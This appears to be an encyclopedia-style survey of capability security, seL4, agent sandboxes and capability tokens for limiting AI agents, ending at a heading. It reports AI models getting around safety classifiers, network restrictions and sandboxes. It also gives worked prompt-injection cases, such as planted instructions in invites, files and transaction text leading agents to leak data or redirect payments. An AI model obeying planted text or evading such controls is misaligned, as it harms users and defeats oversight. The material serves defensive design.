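# Capability security, verified runtimes and proof-carrying code for constraining AI agents

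## AI agents as untrusted programs: background

Capability security, verified runtimes and proof-carrying code are three techniques for running a computer program without having to trust it. With capability security, the program receives a few specific permissions that it cannot forge. A verified runtime checks the program's actions as it runs, using a monitor that has been proved correct. Proof-carrying code comes with a proof that it obeys the rules, and a machine checks the proof before the code runs. Researchers developed these techniques well before today's language models, for other untrusted programs such as a stranger's code on a shared computer. They have since begun to apply them to AI agents.

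### How an agent acts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop inside ordinary software, called the harness. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, which is a request for the harness to perform an operation such as sending an email or running a command. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request or finishes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, defines the harness as everything around the model except the reasoning, including memory and the execution of tools.

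An agent can do almost anything with a single tool. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave each model only Bash, a standard Unix command line, and allowed it one command per turn. The model had to use Bash to read files, edit code, install packages and contact remote servers. They chose this design because people deploy terminal agents with similarly broad access.

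An agent's commands usually run with the permissions of whoever started it, and those permissions rarely fit the task. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose job is to summarise issues from one engineering project. Its credential gives it access to many projects, so the server accepts a request to read any of them as valid.

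### Why the model counts as untrusted

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The model requests the inbox, the harness fetches it, and the messages become part of the model's input. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to collect sensitive messages and forward them to an outside address. The user's request and the stranger's instruction both reach the model as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which one has authority. If the model follows the stranger's instruction, it writes a tool call to send the mail, the harness executes the call under the user's account, and the mail server receives an ordinary request from a logged-in user.

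This is prompt injection, in which text planted in what an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. A similar attack worked against Google's Gemini assistant. According to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), researchers at Miggo Security hid instructions in the description of a calendar invite. When the user later asked about the day's schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company set-ups. Google has since fixed the flaw.

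How often such attacks work depends heavily on the model and the setting. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, and that the success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 mostly older models and found an average success rate of 19.6%, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. They also cite a 2026 competition in which attackers beat all 13 models. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), agents built on GPT-6-generation models controlled robots, and instructions hidden in emails, vendor updates and driver output succeeded between 82% and 91% of the time.

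These tests use different tasks and attacks, so their figures are not directly comparable, and a low attack success rate in one setting may not hold in another. Even where the rate is low, an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

AI agents can also cause harm when no attacker is present. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It collected the computer's variables instead and leaked live passwords.

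A model may also work around a restriction on its own initiative. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5 and found occasional attempts to get past safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports these in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and describes them as attempts to finish the user's task, with no independent goal. That is reassuring about the model's motives, but a network restriction has to hold whatever the motive.

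Millstone and colleagues build on this point. They treat the agent as untrusted, and their guarantees do not require knowing whether a bad request comes from an attack, a model failure or the ordinary pursuit of a task. "Untrusted" means that the system's security must not depend on the model behaving well, not that the model is malicious. A prompt asking the model to be careful fails this standard because the same component would both read the attacker's text and enforce the limit.

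### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The email assistant could do damage because its permission to send mail was always available. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to doors that have no keys and open automatically for approved people. On Unix, for example, a program asks to open a file by name, without presenting a credential, and the system allows or denies the request based on the account the program runs under. A program that Alice starts can therefore open every file Alice can open, whatever the program is for.

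Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic account of what goes wrong, which he calls a nearly true story. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file named (SYSX)STAT. To let it write that file, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

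The company's billing records were in the same directory, in the file (SYSX)BILL. One user learned the file's name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because of the compiler's licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but other sensitive files were in the same directory. The staff added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters", the user who runs it and the company that installed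 it, and cannot keep their permissions apart.

Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it one for the debugging output file. The compiler writes through these capabilities and never handles a file name. A user who is not allowed to write to the billing file has no such capability to give the compiler, so the user cannot direct the compiler to write there.

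*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's confused deputy problem to coding agents. A coding agent takes instructions from both the person who installed it and whatever web page, file or tool description it last retrieved. It uses shell commands, inherited credentials and network connections all under one identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from Hardy's case. First, an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Second, authority passes along a chain of people, software and sub-agents. Third, the hostile request arrives inside a document, whereas Hardy's user made the request explicitly.

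The same paper gives an example of such a chain. A user authorises one agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, and an email in the inbox asks for a payment. The agent delegates the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service then receives a valid credential and executes the request. It can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email started the chain.

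Hardy's compiler contained one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging output, and a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A language model has no such separate pieces, so the harness or the tools must keep the authorities apart.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers already had a standard for a check that sits outside the program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study assumes a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can run arbitrary programs. Its answer is the reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson sets three requirements:

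1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It always runs. The usual name for this condition is complete mediation: no action reaches a protected resource without passing the check.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson checked GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against the list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but most of the operating system ran with this confinement switched off, which violated the second requirement. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse. Several attempts to break in had also succeeded.

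Agents can fail the listed requirements in equally plain ways. A coding agent with a shell may be able to edit the files that contain its own restrictions, and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* counts an agent that can do this as having already escaped mediation.

Anderson's second requirement implies that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. The whole apparatus is now called the trusted computing base, which includes every part that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Designers try to keep it small because an error anywhere in it can void the guarantee.

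Millstone and colleagues describe a system that checks tool calls at a proxy between the agent and a company's data. They name five trusted parties: the platform that identifies the agent, the proxy, the connector that translates each tool call into terms the policy (the rules on which actions are allowed) can refer to, the owner who writes the top-level policy, and the server that executes the request. They do not trust the model, its prompt, the arguments it writes or the text that tools return. If the connector leaves out a field, the policy cannot govern that field, even if the proxy is sound.

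### Three questions to ask of a program

In capability security, a program can use only the objects for which it holds capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may have access to the object it names. A holder can also derive a weaker capability from a stronger one before passing it on, which is called attenuation. An email assistant that only summarises messages could hold a capability to read today's messages and none to send. A planted instruction might still cause the model to try to send an email, but the attempt would fail. If the assistant also has to reply to mail, it must hold some permission to send, and capabilities alone do not stop it from sending the wrong thing to a permitted recipient.

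A runtime monitor intercepts each action a program takes and applies a policy to it. The policy can therefore use details known only at that moment, such as the recipient of an email or the number of messages already sent. Monitors are suited to safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, because a violation occurs at a definite moment and the monitor can intervene just before it. They are not suited to requirements such as "the assistant eventually answers every customer", because there is no single action to block. In a verified runtime, a proof covers the monitor or the system that runs it. seL4, a small operating-system kernel, combines such a proof with capabilities.

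Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in the 1990s, requires whoever supplies a program to also supply a formal proof that it obeys the recipient's rules. Before running the program, the recipient runs a proof checker, a small program that tests whether each step of the proof follows. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can take great effort and ingenuity. The recipient therefore needs to trust neither the author of the code nor the author of the proof, and in principle a language model could be both.

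### What "verified" means

A system is verified when somebody has proved that a mathematical model of it satisfies a specification, a formal statement of what must hold. Anderson already divided the work into proving that the model is secure and demonstrating that the real system corresponds to the model. Either part can be missing. A proof about the design does not rule out programming errors in the code, and even a flawless implementation may fail to meet a requirement that the specification omits.

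Testing checks individual cases. Anderson was sceptical of the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers to assess their security. Such a team could reveal flaws, but if it found none, the system's security would remain unknown. No known team had yet failed to get in. A proof covers every case the model can represent, including those nobody thought to try, but it doesn't cover anything the model leaves out.

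Millstone and colleagues carefully separate what they prove from what they test. They prove that in their model, under stated conditions, the order in which rules match does not change the outcome, and an agent's policy can never allow more than the data's owner permits. They tested, but did not prove, that the released code matches this model. They also measured the effect on agents in a benchmark of 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, the share of runs in which protected data leaked or a forbidden change went through fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, while task completion fell from 79.1% to 60.9%.

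In four trials, the agent's final answer contained an exact protected value that had never entered its input. The agent had reconstructed the value from permitted data. The theorems still held because none of them ruled out such inference, so "proved" here does not mean that the agent cannot leak protected values.

### Comparing the systems

Four questions make it possible to compare systems that otherwise have little in common.

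*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, sorts methods by whether they check an agent's plan before, during or after execution. A check after execution can document a sent email but cannot recall it. What the system checks matters as much as when it checks. If a monitor has access only to the name of the tool being called, it can detect almost nothing about the agent's actions when that tool is a shell.

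The user, a company's security staff, the tool's developer or another language model may write the rules. Dantas and colleagues treat writing the specification as a separate job from verifying and enforcing it, and consider the writing to be the bottleneck.

The trusted computing base is the set of components that people must trust. It may include compilers, hardware and the service that identifies callers, as well as the component with the proof.

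A technique can have decades of theory behind it even though no one has tested whether a language model can do its work under the restrictions. Where trials exist, they often provide little evidence. Dantas and colleagues graded the nine main empirical claims in their field and gave seven the lowest rating for certainty, because each rested on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

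## seL4 and the sandboxes that agents run in

A program can reach files, devices and the network only through the operating system's kernel, the part that runs with full control of the hardware. The kernel is therefore a natural place to limit an AI agent. If the kernel is correct, the agent's harness cannot bypass those limits, even after an attacker has taken over the harness. Most kernels, however, give every program ambient authority. Some researchers have built kernels on capabilities instead, and one of these, seL4, has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

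### Early capability systems

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed capabilities in 1966, in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities and can use only the objects on its list. Hydra, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote in the 1970s, let programmers define new kinds of object and protect them the same way. Norm Hardy, who also wrote *The Confused Deputy*, helped design KeyKOS, which ran on IBM mainframes in the 1980s. In 1999 Jonathan Shapiro and colleagues presented EROS, which brought the KeyKOS design to PC processors and whose performance countered the complaint that capability systems were slow.

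Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that all mainstream systems, and every verified kernel except seL4, still use access-control lists, which record who may use each object.

### How seL4 limits a program

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does as little as possible. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary processes (running programs, each with its own memory). Heiser puts seL4 at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

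The kernel keeps a table of capabilities for each process, in memory that the process cannot write to. To use something outside its own memory, a process gives the kernel a slot number in its table and an operation. The kernel checks whether the capability in that slot permits the operation, and either performs it or returns an error. A process can make up any slot number, but the number only selects from its own table. There is no system-wide name, such as a file path, that it could use to ask for something else.

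These checks take far less time than a language model needs to write a single word. In *safeL4*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2027) found that one access to a kernel object on a Raspberry Pi took 379 processor cycles, which is well under a microsecond.

A process can derive a new capability from one it holds, with the same rights or fewer. For example, a supervisor process that can read and write the memory containing a user's documents can derive a read-only capability and pass it to the process running an agent. It can pass the capability only if a channel already connects the two processes and the supervisor's capability for that channel includes the right to pass capabilities. The kernel records where each capability came from, so when the supervisor revokes the read-only capability at the end of the task, the kernel also removes any copies that the agent's process made or gave away.

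The starting distribution of capabilities therefore limits what can happen later. When the system boots, the kernel gives capabilities for all free memory to one initial process, which divides them among the others. Heiser explains that two subsystems can interact only if this initial process has set up a channel between them. The kernel also never allocates memory on a program's behalf. To create a thread, for instance, a process must supply the memory itself, so it cannot starve other processes by making endless requests.

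### What the seL4 proofs cover

The central proof is of functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's C code does only what the specification allows. The team completed it on 29 July 2009. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, the low-level code that C cannot replace. According to Heiser, verifying 8,500 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools. That is about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines.

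Functional correctness rules out whole classes of attack, such as writing past the end of an array to corrupt the kernel's data. To guard against a flawed specification, the team also proved security properties of the specification. Open Secura's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* defines integrity as "no write without authority" and confidentiality as "no read without authority". Because the code implements the specification, these properties also hold for the code. A hostile program in an agent's process could not alter or read another process's memory unless it held a capability that allowed this.

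The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct. A separate tool now checks that the compiled program behaves as the proof expects of the C code, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. Several assumptions remain:

- **Hardware.** The processor must behave as its manual describes. Physical tampering, or an attack such as Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by accessing neighbouring cells repeatedly, voids the guarantee.
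- **Low-level code.** The proofs leave out the assembler and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, according to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. They also assume correct management of the processor's caches.
- **Timing.** A program might learn a secret from how long an operation takes, and the confidentiality proof does not exclude this.
- **Configuration.** The security proofs apply only if somebody has distributed the capabilities correctly. A process that holds a capability to read the password store may read it.

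What the proofs cover also depends on the version of the kernel. Heiser reports that they apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* lists two advances in 2026: the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, and functional correctness on RISC-V processors for the version that controls how much processor time each task receives. The Foundation also announces there a release that fixes security problems in code the proofs don't cover.

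Mainstream kernels have no such proof because verifying them would take too much work. Heiser cites research finding that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. seL4 could be verified because it is small, but being small also means it has no file system, network software or device drivers. A coding agent needs all of these, along with a shell and a Python interpreter.

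One solution is to run Linux in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. The kernel isolates the virtual machine from the rest of the system, but programs inside it still have ordinary Linux permissions. Another solution is to use an operating system built on seL4, such as LionsOS from the University of New South Wales. The designer of a LionsOS system fixes its components and their permitted connections when configuring it. That works well for a payment terminal, which does the same job every day, but a general-purpose agent receives a new task every few minutes, and each task needs different permissions.

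Companies and governments already use seL4 in electric cars and national security systems. Nobody at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference managed to break into a drone that ran on it. Anderson's argument about tiger teams implies that the hackers' failure is much weaker evidence of security than the proof.

### Capsicum, CHERI and WebAssembly

Three other projects added capabilities to systems that people already used.

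Capsicum, which Robert Watson and colleagues presented in 2010, extends FreeBSD, a version of Unix. A program opens the files it needs and then switches permanently into "capability mode". From then on, the kernel refuses any request that names a file by its global path. The program can use only the files and connections it already has open or that another program hands to it. It can also limit its access to each one, for example to reading. Capsicum has no proof comparable to seL4's, so its protection depends on the large FreeBSD kernel having no exploitable bug.

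CHERI puts capabilities into the processor. In an ordinary program, a pointer is a number that gives a location in memory, and a bug or an attacker can change it to point anywhere. A CHERI pointer also carries the limits of the region it may reach and the operations it permits. A hidden tag marks it as genuine, and the processor clears the tag if a program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data. *Rigorous Engineering for Hardware Security* (Kyndylan Nienhuis and colleagues, 2020) proves security properties of CHERI's instruction set, the definition of what each processor instruction does. The proof does not show that a particular chip follows that definition.

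WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that began in web browsers. A WebAssembly program can reach only its own memory and the functions its host supplies. WASI, its system interface, applies the same rule to files. If the host opens one folder and passes it in, the program has no way to name any folder outside it. The format has had a mathematical definition since 2017. In 2018, Conrad Watt published a machine-checked proof that its type system is sound, meaning that a program that passes the type check cannot perform an undefined operation. The proof covers only the language, so the software that runs WebAssembly, including its implementation of WASI, can still have bugs.

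Some agent software already uses WebAssembly. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenFang, an agent-hosting system that can run modules in a WebAssembly sandbox that limits both instruction count and elapsed time.

### What agents run in today

Most sandboxed agents use more conventional technology than seL4. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel. As Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a single vulnerability in that kernel is enough for an escape. An operating-system sandbox also shares the host's kernel, which applies extra rules to one process. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel must still break out of the virtual machine. Google's gVisor is between a container and a microVM. It handles a container's requests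 in a separate program, which exposes less of the host's kernel.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different arrangement for each of three products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. Claude Code, the coding agent, runs on the user's own machine. It originally asked permission before each write, command or network access, but users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as they piled up. Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox that allows writing only inside the project folder and blocks the network by default, which cut permission requests by 84%.

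Claude Cowork is for office workers, who may not be able to judge whether a command is safe, so it uses a full virtual machine. The machine can reach the folder the user selects and a settings folder, and the user's stored passwords stay outside it. At first the whole agent ran inside the machine, so the product became unusable when the machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside.

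In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among routine steps, asked it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the legitimate user, so the model had little reason to treat it as an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of reach.

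Prasakis (2026, *SideKernel*) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 (38.2%) currently ran a sandbox, while 35 had never used one. Most of the non-users said they had never considered it. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a Zurich start-up community and a university course, and treats the result as an informal signal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary users could well be lower.

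Performance overhead does not seem to be the obstacle to sandboxing agents. Wang and Zheng (2026) report that Sandlock, their Linux sandbox for agents, adds about five milliseconds to a program's startup time. Current and former sandbox users in Prasakis's survey complained about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work and sharing files. SideKernel, the microVM Prasakis built in response, automatically opens the user's current folder inside the sandbox, so the agent can delete anything in it. Prasakis accepts this risk for convenience.

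None of these sandboxes comes with a proof like seL4's. Anthropic reports that the widely used components, including gVisor and the virtual machine software, have been dependable, and that the weak points were in code it wrote itself. Prasakis also cites a case in which an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox and reached the internet, so it would be unwise to make stronger claims.

### Operating systems designed for agents

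Several groups have proposed operating systems for agents. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design from the Chinese technology company Tencent, starts from the mismatch between an agent's task and its permissions.

In AgenticOS, the agent must submit a manifest before it starts, listing the documents, websites and tools that the task requires. The system then builds an environment that contains only the matching operations. For example, an agent might receive an operation that fetches data from one website but no general ability to open a connection. If the manifest mentions no network access, the environment contains no network functions. A separate gateway holds the passwords and carries out the approved operations.

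Zhao and colleagues call this a conceptual architecture and have not built it. The design calls for a minimal kernel, verified the way seL4 was, that does not exist either. They concede that an agent could leak data by combining permitted operations, such as fetching a confidential document, summarising it and uploading the summary. To address this, they propose attaching information-flow labels, which mark data as secret or untrustworthy wherever it goes, and requiring human approval for risky combinations.

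AgentKernel, by Zou and colleagues at Tsinghua University, would sit on top of an ordinary kernel. It controls an agent's access to the model, to tools and to stored memory. Its rule for combining permissions is intersection:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Here S_dev is the set of actions the developer allows, S_ops the set the operator allows, and S_ctx the set that suits the current context. If the developer allows reading, writing and sending, the operator allows reading and sending, and the context allows only reading, then the agent can only read. An agent can give a sub-agent only permissions that the agent itself has, which is attenuation again. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel determines which files and network addresses the tool needs and has the Linux kernel enforce that list on the tool and every process it starts.

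This design assumes that the Linux kernel enforces the list correctly. Its trusted computing base also includes language models that judge whether inputs and actions look safe, which is hard to reconcile with Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the trusted computing base is large. They have postponed formal verification and have not yet fully measured the design's speed or security.

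A third system, *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), does exist as working software. It is a layer that gives each agent process a set of capabilities and checks them when an operation touches a resource. An operation goes ahead only if the process holds a suitable capability, the current task permits the operation, a policy or a person approves it, and enough of the process's budget remains. Human approval cannot make up for a missing capability. An agent can write itself a new tool, but the tool gives it no new authority over existing files or services.

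In Zhang's main evaluation, all 33 tasks succeeded, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 checks of each kind. Zhang also ran 42 trials with a real language model, but presents the results as describing only the set-up tested, not as rates to expect elsewhere. The software's security depends on the Python interpreter and the host operating system being trustworthy, and Zhang states that it is not a verified sandbox. None of the three systems runs on a verified kernel, because AgenticOS is only a design, AgentKernel relies on Linux, and Agent libOS relies on whatever operating system hosts it.

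### Proper and improper refunds

Even a verified kernel would not stop an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to use. For example, a shop's customer-service agent might issue refunds through a payment company's server. When a customer returns a £40 kettle, the agent refunds the card that paid for it. Later, text planted in a support message leads the agent to send £4,000 to a stranger's account.

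In both cases, the harness opens an encrypted connection to the same server and sends a short message. The kernel permits the connection only if the process holds the right capability. The process, capability and destination are the same for both messages, and the amount and account number inside them are encrypted. Refusing the connection would also stop the proper refund.

Zou and colleagues similarly point out that when an agent writes a file, the kernel can check whether the agent is allowed to write there, but not whether the contents came from a memory that an attacker had poisoned.

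This has already happened with a network sandbox. Claude Cowork's virtual machine allowed connections to api.anthropic.com because the product needs that service to work. An outside researcher placed a file in the user's folder containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed them and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network filter let the files through because their destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now says that approving a destination grants access to every function available there. It also added a check inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session key.

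On seL4, the shop could similarly give the connection to the payment company to a small, separate refund service, and give the agent only a capability to send requests to that service. The service would compare each request with the order and refuse any refund above the original price or to a card other than the one used to pay. The kernel's proofs would support the claim that the agent has no other route to the payment company, provided the shop distributed the capabilities correctly. They would not cover the refund service's rules. If the shop keeps no record of returned goods, for example, the service will still approve a £40 refund for a kettle that the customer kept.

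## Capability tokens for tool calls

The shop's refund service follows an old pattern in capability programming, in which a small program controls a powerful resource and callers get access only to the small program. Programmers have studied how to design such limited permissions since the 1970s, and several groups have recently applied the resulting methods to individual tool calls.

### The object-capability model

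Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, set out the theory along with E, a programming language built on it. An E program consists of objects, which are pieces of code with their own private data. One object can affect another only by sending it a message, and to do that it needs a reference to the other object. The reference is the capability. Miller lists the only four ways in which an object B can come to hold a reference to an object C:

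1. B already holds the reference when the program starts.
2. B creates C.
3. An object A, which holds a reference to C, creates B and builds the reference into it.
4. A holds references to both B and C, and sends B a message containing the reference to C.

If no chain of references could bring C within B's reach, B can never affect C, whatever code B contains. A reviewer can therefore follow the references to work out the most an untrusted object could ever reach, without reading its code. Many languages have similar objects but don't fully enforce these limits. C++ lets a program forge a reference from a number. In Java, two objects can interact through global variables without holding references to each other.

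A reference gives full and permanent access to its object. To grant less access, which is called attenuation, a programmer writes an intermediate object and hands out a reference to that instead. The intermediate object might pass on read requests but refuse write requests.

Revocation uses an intermediate object too. In a pattern David Redell described in 1974, the programmer creates two objects that share an on/off switch. B receives the first, the caretaker, which forwards every message to C while the switch is on. The programmer keeps the second, which controls the switch. Once the switch is off, B still has its reference, but the caretaker returns an error for every message.

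The caretaker fails if C replies to B with a direct reference to itself. A membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that crosses it, in either direction, in a caretaker controlled by the same switch. It lets plain data through unwrapped, because nobody can take back what B has already learned. Likewise, revoking an AI agent's access to a file does not remove the file's contents from the text the model has read.

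*Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) presents a way to prove that object capability patterns work even when untrusted code uses them. Its proofs are machine-checked.

Endo, a JavaScript framework, is a direct descendant of E. The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask relies on Endo's hardened version of JavaScript to help sandbox third-party plugins. Endo's demonstration program, the Pet Dæmon, runs confined plugins and lets users send, receive and use capabilities under readable names.

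### Macaroons

The programming language prevents code from forging capabilities within one program. A capability sent across a network is data, which anyone can write, so cryptography has to prevent forgery there. The simplest method is a random number too long to guess.

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that any holder can restrict further and no holder can loosen. They rely on a keyed hash H, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The service that owns the resource keeps a secret key K and issues a token containing an identifier and the code s₀. To add a restriction r₁, the holder uses s₀ as the key for a new code, s₁, and passes on s₁ in place of s₀:

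s₀ = H(K, identifier)

s₁ = H(s₀, r₁)

Suppose an email assistant holds a macaroon for a mailbox. It adds "read only" and then "expires at 18:00", and passes the two restrictions and the code s₂ to a sub-agent. The sub-agent would need s₁ to remove the expiry time, but it never received s₁. It can still add another restriction, such as "today's messages only". When the sub-agent presents the token, the mail service recomputes the chain from K and checks every restriction.

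The invoice agent described earlier delegated work to a finance sub-agent without passing on its read-only limit. If the invoice agent's credential had been a macaroon with that limit, the sub-agent could not have used it to make a payment. However, anyone who steals a copy of a macaroon can use it unless a restriction ties it to a particular holder.

### One payment through AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses short-lived tokens to authorize individual tool calls. The model proposes a call with a stated purpose. A policy engine applies fixed rules to decide whether to allow the call and, if so, issues a signed token. A separate gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the tool.

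The token names the agent, action, resource, session and stated purpose. It also sets an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. An agent can delegate a token to a sub-agent in the same session, but cannot extend its expiry time or increase its maximum number of uses.

Suppose a user asks a banking assistant to pay £900 in rent to the account ending 4417. The assistant checks the balance, reads the recent transactions and then proposes the payment, giving "pay_bill" as its purpose. The policy engine checks seven conditions:

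- The agent is not in a sandbox as punishment for earlier behaviour.
- The tool is in the catalogue.
- The recipient's account number came from an acceptable source.
- The policy permits the stated purpose.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent holds a valid token for the balance check, which must come first.
- The new token would not create a forbidden combination with others the agent holds.

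All seven hold, so the engine issues a token and the payment goes through.

Suppose the description of one transaction contains a planted instruction to send the rent to another account, and the model follows it. The new request has the same agent, action, resource, session and purpose as the proper one. The attacker needs only one payment, so the limits on time and number of uses don't help. The stated purpose doesn't help either, because the model supplies it. Scoping alone cannot distinguish the two payments, since they differ only in the recipient, which is an argument of the call and not part of the token's scope.

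The third condition catches the attack. The policy marks the user's request as trusted and free-text fields, such as transaction descriptions, as untrusted. AgentCap records the values that came from each source and refuses a recipient that appears only in untrusted text.

This check protects only the arguments that the policy lists. The sample policy lists the recipient but not the amount, so planted text could still raise the rent to £9,000. The token contains no arguments, so the software that requests it must send the tool the same recipient that the engine approved. Suresh and Gao count that software as trusted.

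They tested AgentCap on two benchmarks of prompt injection, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054), running each set-up once:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
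| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to produce a misleading answer, which requires no tool call. The others used an argument or field that the policy did not cover. Suresh and Gao finalized the AgentDojo policies before the test, but they based them on the benchmark's tools and user tasks. A company will rarely know this precisely what its agent will do.

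AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. The score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused or suspicious call. After three in a row it is 0.274, and AgentCap revokes all the agent's tokens and sandboxes it. This stops an attacker from probing forever, but it also means that planted text can disable an agent by provoking three refusals. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, so even one refusal blocks them, and at the default recovery rate the agent would need 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8.

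### What popular frameworks check

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) looked for a similar check, one that compares the values in a model's tool call with a policy before the tool runs. The audit covered three packages for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

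All three packages let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether a particular payment to a particular account is allowed. Developers can add such a check. Mellafe Zuvic presents the results as design gaps, not as specific vulnerabilities.

Mellafe Zuvic also tested LangChain with a simulated merchant. LangChain's default code executed a fixed tool call, standing in for a compromised model's output, that changed the merchant's payout account to "acct_ATTACKER_999". A companion test on LlamaIndex gave the same result. The finding about Stripe is based only on reading its public code and does not cover its servers.

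ScopeGate, a simple checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote and that contains no language model, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list. After a repair, it also blocked all 48 hand-written attempts to get around it. An earlier version had a serious bug that let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that software uses for undefined results. ScopeGate had tested whether the amount exceeded the limit, and that comparison is always false for this value.

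### Which resources, for how long, and who decides

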